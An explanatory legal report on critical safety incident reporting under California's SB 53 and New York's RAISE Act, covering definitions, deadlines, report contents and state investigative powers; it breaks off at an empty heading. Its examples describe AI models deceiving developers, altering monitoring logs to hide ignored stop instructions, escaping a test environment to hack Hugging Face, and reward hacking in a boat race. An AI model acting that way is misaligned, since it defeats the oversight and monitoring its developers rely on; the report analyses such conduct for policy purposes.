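# Critical safety incident reporting under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

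## The two laws and whom they cover

California and New York have laws requiring companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models to report certain serious failures to a state office. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) applies from 1 January 2027. Both laws call the events that companies must report "critical safety incidents". The four kinds include a loss of control that kills or injures someone and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

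Reports under SB 53 go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and reports under the RAISE Act go to an office within New York's Department of Financial Services (the "DFS office").

Both are transparency laws. Developers must disclose how they handle risk and may not make misleading statements about it, but neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

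### From a veto to two statutes

In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut the whole system down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state board to oversee them.

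Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted any California rule to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to lead a working group. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended a hybrid system for incident reporting that would require developers to report and let users do so voluntarily. The report argued that frontier developers know more than anyone else about their own models, and it cited tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about smoking and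 lung cancer as the precedent to avoid.

SB 53 follows that report in outline, though it kept the size test that Newsom had criticised and changed the duties. The Assembly committee called the new bill "very light-touch", and late amendments made it lighter still by removing, among other things, a requirement for independent audits. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), the working group's leaders welcomed a step towards the "trust but verify" principles of their report. Without the audit requirement, however, the law relies more on trust than on verification.

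New York's process was more complicated. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes that lawmakers would pass later, an arrangement New York calls a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, it cleared the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. These dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the whole article of the General Business Law that the 2025 act had created and replaces it with a new one of the same number. Much of the new article matches SB 53 word for word.

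Many summaries of the RAISE Act from 2025 and early 2026 describe the original text, which has been repealed and replaced under the same name. Judging by the changes listed in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a summary describes the old text if it gives penalties of $10 million and $30 million or defines "large" developers by computing rather than revenue. The current maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The old text was also due to take effect 90 days after enactment.

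### Who has to comply

Coverage depends on the size of a training run and, for the heavier duties, on revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one that a developer has trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its default threshold for models with "systemic risk" ten times lower, at 10^25.

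The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The wording is less clear about companies that build on someone else's model. It could mean that a firm that only fine-tunes a model must count the original developer's operations as its own.

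A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A developer therefore qualifies when it starts a sufficiently large training run, well before any release. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York's definitions are the same.

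Both laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must therefore report an incident but risks no such fine under either act if it doesn't. Probably few companies are in this position, because training runs of that size are expensive, though a well-funded startup with few customers could be. News coverage tends to blur the distinction between frontier developers and large frontier developers. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* both present the New York law as one for companies with revenue above $500 million.

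The laws differ in geographic reach and exemptions. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, so it can cover a company with its headquarters elsewhere. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers think it may therefore reach beyond California. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. SB 53 has no academic exemption, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

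Both statutes also rely heavily on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

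### The duties around incident reporting

The laws require several kinds of disclosure besides incident reports. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large ones must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Large frontier developers must also send the state office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, whether or not those models are available to the public.

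SB 53 protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. The RAISE Act has no such protection, but unlike SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the DFS office and share its operating costs.

### How a model is made and used

Readers need a little background on the technology, because what any of these documents can establish about a failure depends on how failures arise.

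A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer feeds in training data, mostly text at first, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model is general but rough. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to typical questions.

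In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring program or a person grades the attempt, and training shifts the model's weights towards whatever scored well. Engineers call the tasks, the simulated surroundings and the scoring together a reinforcement-learning environment. A well-known weakness of the method is that a model can score well without doing what its developers intended. The Assembly committee illustrated this with an early experiment by Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, in which a system was learning to play a boat-racing video game with points as its goal. The system found a harbour where the bonus items kept reappearing and drove in circles there, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning the race.

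Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. An investigator can see what a stage of training changed by comparing the checkpoints from before and after it, if both were kept.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, and its behaviour depends on both the weights and the setup around them. The prompt is the instructions and other material the model receives. Tools let it act, for instance by browsing the web or running commands on a computer. Permissions determine which files, accounts and networks those tools can reach. A model that uses tools to work through a long task with little supervision is usually called an agent. The same weights can run in thousands of setups at once, from a bank's customer-service chat to the developer's own test machines.

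### Did the failure come from training?

"Attribution to training" is the finding that different training would have prevented the failure under the same conditions of use. In principle, one can test for it by keeping the prompt, tools and permissions the same, swapping in weights that had different training (such as an earlier checkpoint or a version retrained without one suspect environment), and seeing whether the failure goes away. This takes many runs because the same model can behave differently from one run to the next. In the boat race, the test would be to leave the game unchanged and reward finishing instead of points, and training would be responsible if the circling stopped.

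In a different sort of mishap, an administrator mistakenly connects a coding agent to a live customer database instead of a copy, and the agent follows an instruction to empty it. Almost any model would have done the same, so retraining this one would not address the cause.

Real cases often have mixed causes, since either a change in training or a change in the setup might have prevented the harm. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack that November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mostly blames the setup, alleging that OpenAI used an exploitable testing environment, left out safeguards and missed warning signs. But it also alleges that OpenAI's models often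 take destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks, a tendency that could well come from training. Both allegations can be true, and proving one would not settle whether the other is true.

The cause of an incident determines how far the problem extends. If someone left a network connection open, the company can close it, and only people with a similar setup need a warning. If the cause was a tendency in the model's weights, closing the connection would block one route to harm, but the tendency may show up again wherever the model runs. It may also pass to later models that start from the same checkpoint or train in the same environments.

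### The legal position in late 2026

SB 53 remained in force in November 2026, when The Paypers still gave its reporting deadline as 15 days, as in the enacted text. In New York, the DFS office is now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the office's online portal is open and that registration is due by 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. According to Infobae, Hochul has talked of extending the RAISE Act, possibly to require emergency shut-off mechanisms.

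Neither law appears to have faced a direct court challenge by late November 2026. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That case is not a challenge to either law, since the state is the plaintiff. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes.

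The case to watch concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block it, arguing among other things that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 5 March 2026, and the company appealed. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that the judge did not uphold the law, but held only that the company had not shown it was likely to win. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the appeal court applied the strictest First Amendment test and struck AB 2013 down, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

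That outcome looked unlikely after the hearing on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's recent decisions in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. If California lost, the ruling would probably threaten the published frameworks and transparency reports more than the incident reports, which go to a state office in confidence. The ruling would not bind federal courts in New York.

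Federal action is another source of uncertainty. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes a December 2025 presidential order against state AI rules. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal to bar state laws on model development for three years.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds stay the same unless lawmakers vote to change them.

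## What must be reported, by when and in what form

Frontier developers have to report an event only if it fits the legal definition of a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature put its definition in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and the New York State Senate's bill repeats it in section 1420 of the General Business Law. Four kinds of event qualify:

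- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

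Only deception can be reportable before anyone is harmed. Even serious events need no report if they are not on the list. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California did not consider the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to have met the threshold.

Only the developer must report, whether or not it has released the model. A hospital or bank that runs someone else's model does not have to file a report, though both states let any member of the public submit one.

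### Stolen or altered weights

A theft of model weights is not reportable by itself, even though anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards and monitoring. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights in March and use the model in July to attack a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The developer has nothing to report until July, and has to report then only if it finds out what happened.

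A developer may well not find out about harm that happens outside its own systems. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which stress-tested reporting triggers, identified a class of incidents, including theft of weights, in which the developer can see the dangerous event but not the harm.

Neither law defines "unauthorized access" or "bodily injury". Copying the weights for a rival company would presumably count as unauthorized access even if the engineer who did it had a valid password. It is less clear whether opening the files against company policy would count. The definition of catastrophic risk specifies "serious" injury, but "bodily injury" has no such qualifier, so a broken finger would seem to be enough. Neither law restricts who gains access, so a model that copied its own weights to an outside server could fit the wording if someone was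 physically harmed as a result.

### Catastrophic harm

Both laws require developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk once the risk "materializes", but neither defines that word. The thresholds for a catastrophic risk are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

This is the only way property damage can be reportable without injury or deception, and the threshold is very high. A model that carried out a cyberattack on its own and caused $900 million of damage would not meet it.

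The law is less clear about a dangerous event that causes fewer casualties than it might have. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent to a terrorist, whose attack injures ten people. On a strict reading, the risk defined in the law has not materialised, because it is a risk of more than 50 casualties. On a looser reading, it has, because the kind of event the law covers has happened and caused harm, and the clause itself sets no minimum amount of harm. The strict reading fits the definition better, since the number is part of it, but a lawyer for the state could reply that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Until a court or an official settles the question, careful developers could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same attack.

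The words "single incident" in the definition of catastrophic risk cause a similar difficulty. Someone might use one model to steal small sums from a million people over several months, for a total of more than $1 billion. That could count as one incident or a million, depending on how "incident" is defined, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that neither state's law nor the EU's AI Act defines the general term.

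The definition of catastrophic risk excludes some harms. Developers can disregard a risk from information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this type. They can also disregard lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The word "foreseeable" may create a further exclusion. If a model caused a kind of disaster that nobody could have foreseen, a developer might argue that no catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, had materialised. That would be an odd result for a law meant to alert officials to new dangers, and a court might well reject the argument.

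The repealed text of the RAISE Act instead tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

### Loss of control

No minimum number of casualties applies to loss of control. One injured person is enough, if the loss of control caused the injury.

Neither law defines "loss of control," which makes the term hard to apply. If an AI agent directing warehouse machines ignores a command to stop and a machine breaks a worker's arm, most people would probably call that a loss of control. If the agent causes the same injury by carrying out a mistaken instruction, most people would call it an accident. But an administrator might give the agent wider permissions than intended, and the agent might use them in a way nobody expected. The statutes don't help classify a case like this, where the agent had permission to do something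 nobody intended.

The loss-of-control clause also doesn't specify whose control matters, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user". If a customer could no longer stop an agent, that might therefore count as loss of control, even if the developer could still have shut it down.

The clause does not apply when nobody is hurt. If an agent broke out of a test environment, spread to other companies' computers and deleted their data, the developer would have to report it only if the deception or catastrophic-harm provision applied. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations include expanding incident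 reporting, as described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These proposals have not changed the definition in force.

### Deception of the developer

Descriptions of SB 53 often leave out the deception provision. CalMatters, for instance, describes the law as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. The omission matters because a developer's duty to report a near miss depends on this provision, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* identifies as the only trigger in SB 53 that does not require confirmed harm.

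The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer, and the deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that lies to a customer, or tricks an outside website into letting it in, has not deceived its developer. A model that falsely claims to have finished a piece of work has deceived someone, but it has not necessarily interfered with any control. A model that alters a log so that its developer's monitoring software misses what it did would fit these conditions much better.

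Neither law explains how to tell a deceptive technique from an error. Models produce false statements for many reasons, but the words "to subvert" imply a purpose. Engineers can only infer a purpose from what the model wrote and did, so a developer inclined to classify the behavior as a malfunction will often be able to justify doing so.

The deception must also have happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers deliberately run tests that give a model an opportunity to deceive them, and without this exclusion a developer that tested more would have more to report. "This behavior" most naturally means deception to get around controls. If a developer is testing how well a model can hack, and the model unexpectedly hides its activity from the people running the test, the exclusion would not seem to apply, because the evaluation was designed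 to elicit hacking rather than deception. Ordinary training probably does not count as an evaluation, although a developer could argue that a training environment built to tempt the model into cheating does.

The last condition, that the model acted "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to apply. Neither law defines the baseline for the increase, which could be the risk before the deception, the risk the developer estimated when it last assessed the model, or the risk from a typical model of the same size. Neither law specifies how large an increase must be to be material, or how to measure it.

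If a model edits a log to hide that it skipped a safety test, two developers acting in good faith could disagree about whether to report it. One might decide that a skipped test has no bearing on whether 50 people will die, and file nothing. The other might decide that a model able to falsify its logs could also conceal a cyberattack, and report it. Because the developer decides first, and officials may never hear of an event it doesn't report, the provision will probably produce fewer reports than its broad first half suggests. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that a clause of this kind "determines whether a preharm event is reportable at all".

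### A wider definition, for whistleblowers only

California has a second definition of "critical safety incident", which people sometimes cite by mistake. It is in section 1107 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added as part of its protections for employees who raise concerns. The Labor Code definition is wider in two ways. It includes stolen or altered weights that lead to property damage or loss, not only those that lead to death or injury. In addition, all four kinds of event cover any foundation model, including models below the 10^26 threshold.

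Neither difference changes what a developer must report. The Labor Code uses the term to identify which employees are protected. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose job is to prevent costly thefts of model weights is therefore protected, even though her employer would not have to report such a theft if it hurt nobody.

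*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* confuses the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident with the reporting definition in the Business and Professions Code. It lists "death, bodily injury, or property damage" as the outcomes that make a theft of weights a critical safety incident, and cites section 1107(d)(1). Property damage comes from the Labor Code definition, which is at 1107(c)(1), but "(d)(1)" is the numbering in the Business and Professions Code. A company that relied on the wrong definition would at worst report too much, but a policymaker would wrongly believe that California already requires companies to report thefts that cause property damage but no death or injury.

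### Deadlines

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an article for in-house lawyers, cites "discover" as an undefined term that companies should define for themselves. It could mean the moment an engineer notices what the model did, or the moment the company concludes that the event meets the legal definition. The two could be weeks apart when the provision is as uncertain as the one on deception.

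New York's deadline is 72 hours, and the RAISE Act is more specific about when the time starts. It starts either when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The Act doesn't specify which governs if they fall on different days. The earlier is the sensible reading, because a company normally has grounds for a belief before it makes a formal determination, and the reasonable-belief test would have no effect if the company could always wait for that determination. The test also depends on the facts the developer has, so a developer cannot delay the deadline by declining to draw the conclusion.

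For example, at 17:00 on Wednesday 3 March 2027, a developer's engineers find that a model used inside the company has been altering monitoring records, and the facts support a reasonable belief that this is a critical safety incident. The New York report is due 72 hours later, by 17:00 on Saturday 6 March. The RAISE Act has no weekend exception of its own. The California report is due by Thursday 18 March, 15 days after the discovery.

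A slower investigation would separate the dates further. Suppose the engineers have the same facts on 3 March, but the company's lawyers do not decide until 20 March that the event qualifies. New York's deadline is still 6 March. California's is still 18 March if "discovering" refers to the engineers' find, but 4 April if it refers to the lawyers' conclusion. On the second reading, California's deadline is 29 days after New York's.

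A company subject to both laws will probably follow New York's shorter deadline and send much the same text to both states. Cal OES would then receive reports sooner without any change in California law, at least for models that the company develops, deploys or operates partly in New York.

Both laws have a faster rule for emergencies. A developer must disclose a critical safety incident within 24 hours of discovering that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must tell an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, which need not be Cal OES or the DFS office. If the engineers in the March example discovered at noon on Friday 5 March that the altered records had concealed a fault in a chemical plant's safety system, the developer would have until noon on Saturday to alert an appropriate authority, five hours before its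 New York report was due.

The ordinary deadline applies "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean either that this emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report or that the developer must make both. A cautious developer would make both, since telling only the local police would leave the state office uninformed.

The 24-hour emergency rule is also narrow, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Apart from deception, an event becomes a critical safety incident only after harm has occurred. The rule therefore mainly covers deception that puts lives in danger, and incidents that have already caused harm and threaten to cause more. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced an attack for the next morning, nobody would have been hurt yet, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not require the company to give a warning, though other laws might.

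The EU's AI Act instead varies the deadline with the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists the limits as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. California's ordinary deadline matches the longest of these, and New York's is close to the shortest.

### What a report must contain

Section 22757.13 of California's code and section 1422 of New York's give the same four items for a report:

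- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could give the date, the description, the reasons and the internal use in a few lines. For the March example, it might write that on 3 March 2027 a model in internal use altered monitoring records to hide that it had ignored an instruction to stop. It might add that it considers this a critical safety incident because a model that can hide its activity from monitoring could hide a cyberattack. Such a report would seem to comply with both laws.

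A report with only the four required items would leave out most of what an investigator would want. Neither law requires the developer to explain the cause, name the model or its version, attach logs or prompts, or describe how it trained the model. The report also need not include how many people were hurt, whether the model is still running, or when the developer discovered the incident. Without the discovery date, an official who has only the four items cannot check whether the report arrived on time.

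The date of the incident may be hard to determine, because neither law specifies which date to use for a prolonged incident. If a model altered records on and off for two months before anyone noticed, the developer would have to choose between the first alteration, the last one and the whole period.

Federal courts also use the phrase "short and plain statement" for the claim that opens a civil lawsuit. A brief statement is enough there because each side can later demand documents from the other.

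The laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban would cover much of what an incident report contains. It exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest early guess about what happened would usually be allowed, even if it later proved wrong.

Early reports will often contain guesses, especially in New York, where a developer may be writing before its engineers know why the model behaved as it did. Both laws let a developer file an amended report if it discovers more information, but neither requires it to. A developer could therefore report that the cause was unknown, establish it a month later and never tell the state.

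### The official forms

Cal OES receives reports through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for information on cyber threats. No official reporting system existed when SB 53 took effect, and the Mondaq article's advice was to use the contact details on the Cal OES website in the meantime. Developers and members of the public can now submit incident reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which links to it. Large frontier developers also use the portal to submit their periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

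The page does not list the questions on the form, so Cal OES may ask for more than the four items. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to include those items but does not rule out others. However, a developer that left an extra question blank would have a good defence, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no general power to make rules about the contents of reports. It authorises Cal OES to make regulations on incident reporting only about federal equivalents.

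New York's DFS office has opened a registration portal but does not appear to have published an incident form as of late November 2026. It will have more freedom than Cal OES in designing one, because the RAISE Act authorises it to make rules to implement the law and to consider additional reporting requirements, expressly including information after a critical safety incident. Using that power could make New York's reports much fuller than California's.

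California also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold. New York's law contains no such encouragement. The threshold could matter early in a large training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins the run, but its model becomes a "frontier model" only once training has used more than 10^26 operations. If the model deceived its developer before then, the developer could argue that no frontier model was involved and that any report would be voluntary.

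Federal reporting might one day replace reporting to the states. Cal OES and the DFS office may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as its own state's, and a developer may then choose to follow the federal rules. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* lists this designation among the New York office's functions. A developer that chose the federal rules would have to send New York copies of its federal reports when it filed them. SB 53 does not require copies, and it allows Cal OES to designate a federal rule under which California receives no incident reports.

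### Confidentiality and annual reports

Members of the public, including journalists, cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. SB 53 exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such a limit, and they said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The RAISE Act exempts the reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, even after the DFS office passes them to another government body.

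Cal OES must also take all necessary precautions to limit access to "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. That instruction appears in a passage about the periodic risk summaries, but the wording is broad enough to cover incident reports. If it does cover them, a developer's answer on internal use also determines how many officials may read the rest of the report. New York similarly requires reasonable precautions and limits access to authorised staff.

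None of this prevents a developer from publishing its own account. But if it doesn't, the public's main source of information will be a report that Cal OES must produce each year, "beginning January 1, 2027", with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. The wording doesn't clearly make the first report due on that day. The same Act sets a firmer deadline for the Department of Technology, which must finish its review "on or before" 1 January 2027. Cal OES could probably publish later that year and still comply.

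As Johnson (2025) pointed out, the public won't know which models pose a threat because Cal OES's public reports are anonymized. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Aggregation works well for hundreds of similar events, such as road accidents. But perhaps half a dozen companies train models of this size, and there may be only one or two reportable incidents in a year, so almost any useful detail could identify the company. A cautious office may publish little more than a count, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail.

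Both offices must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public, so a credible warning from an outside researcher could go unreviewed and never appear in the count. A low count could mean that few incidents happened, but it could equally mean that developers discovered few or interpreted the definition narrowly.

New York's first annual report is due a year later, from 1 January 2028. Besides the anonymised incident data, the DFS office must include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law it recommends. It could, for example, propose a clearer definition of loss of control. Cal OES has no such instruction. California reviews definitions separately each year, but the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page does not list "critical safety incident" among the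 terms for review.

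## Who reviews a report and what they can demand

Cal OES and the DFS office must review every incident report they receive from frontier developers, but neither law defines "review" or requires the offices to investigate the incident, question the developer or reach a view on the cause. An official who read the report, filed it and counted it in the annual total would seem to have complied.

In the earlier example, a developer reports in March 2027 that a model altered monitoring records to hide that it had ignored an instruction to stop. An official who wanted to check this account would need the original records, the prompt and the model's permissions. To find out whether training caused the behavior, the official would also need the weights and a way to run them. The developer doesn't have to include any of this in its report, so someone would have to obtain it afterwards.

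### Passing the report on

Under SB 53, both Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Cal OES does not have to tell the Attorney General about a report, which is an odd gap because only the Attorney General can sue a developer for filing a late or false one.

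New York's rules make referral easier. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the DFS office may send reports to other government bodies and must at least consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. The office may weigh trade secrets and security but doesn't have to. The Act's phrase "other governmental entities" is broad enough to include Cal OES, while California's list doesn't clearly include other states' regulators. New York could therefore probably share a report with California more easily than California could with New York.

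### What the two laws let officials ask for

SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand weights, training data, prompts or logs. It also doesn't let the office order a developer to answer questions or admit an inspector. Cal OES can still ask, and a company that wants good relations with the state may well cooperate, but refusing would not breach the act. Officials who want to verify a developer's account of an incident have to find the power in some other law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, says the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but the text of SB 53 doesn't support that description for incident reports.

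The RAISE Act doesn't expressly grant this kind of power either, though it makes inquiries easier for the DFS office. Section 1428 requires each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement naming three contacts responsible for receiving inquiries from the DFS office and other government bodies. In the March example, an official could call the first contact and ask for the altered records. The contact would have to take the call, but the section doesn't require the company to hand anything over.

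The disclosure statement may be more useful. It must contain "all the information required by the office", so the DFS office could perhaps use it to ask in advance how long a company keeps its agents' logs. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or to correct false information in it. The office can impose this fine itself, but it needs the Attorney General to sue over an unreported incident.

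The office could also use its rulemaking power in section 1429 to require a second, fuller report that includes the relevant logs. Because the section authorises rules, it would seem strained for a developer to argue that the office may only "consider" additional reporting requirements, not impose them. Requiring model weights would be harder to defend than requiring logs, because "information" in a reporting rule doesn't naturally mean a working copy of the model.

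Material that a developer sent later under such a rule might not count as part of the incident report, so it might not be exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. The general exceptions for trade secrets would probably protect much of it, but the rule should specify whether the incident report exemption applies.

### Subpoenas in California

California's general investigative law, Government Code sections 11180 and following, lets the head of a state department investigate subjects within the department's jurisdiction and violations of law. The department head can subpoena witnesses and records, send a company written questions, and ask a court to order compliance if the company refuses. An investigation doesn't require a prior lawsuit or incident report.

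Courts have not required much of these subpoenas. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), an antitrust case, California's Supreme Court upheld subpoenas the Attorney General had issued under these sections. It required that the agency have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand not be too indefinite and that the information be reasonably relevant.

The Attorney General has these powers as head of the state's Department of Justice. The director of Cal OES probably has them too, because the Government Code gives that official the powers of a department head. It is less certain that a developer's training records fall within the jurisdiction of an emergency office. Cal OES could argue that SB 53 requires it to review incident reports, and that it can't do so properly without evidence. A developer could reply that the legislature listed what Cal OES may do with reports and did not include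 investigation. The question appears to be untested.

A department head can subpoena any "writing", which California's Evidence Code defines to include symbols recorded in any form, however they are stored. Logs, prompts and training data easily fit that definition. Model weights plausibly fit too, since they are numbers saved in files, but a developer would surely resist handing them over and a court might impose strict conditions.

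A successful subpoena gets the state material that already exists, but it doesn't clearly oblige the company to run new tests. Determining whether training caused a failure may require rerunning the failure a hundred times or retraining the model without one suspect environment. The state would have to persuade the company to run those tests, or run them itself with suitable computers and a copy of the original setup.

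California Attorney General Rob Bonta has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, a frontier developer, as part of an inquiry into "cybersecurity incidents and risks", according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement did not name the statute he was using or list what he had demanded. The inquiry did not depend on SB 53's reporting duty, since California did not consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that an OpenAI spokesman said the company looked forward to providing information.

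Less than seven weeks later, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also claims OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, while disclosing 27 to the public.

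This is one side's account, written to win a case. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported the response of OpenAI's spokesman, who said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. But if the state's description is roughly right, subpoenas had produced a count of incidents and a little correspondence, far too little to establish what caused any of them. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a passage in which Bonta concedes that the "true extent" of the alleged violations is unknown and blames OpenAI's lack of transparency.

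### Subpoenas in New York

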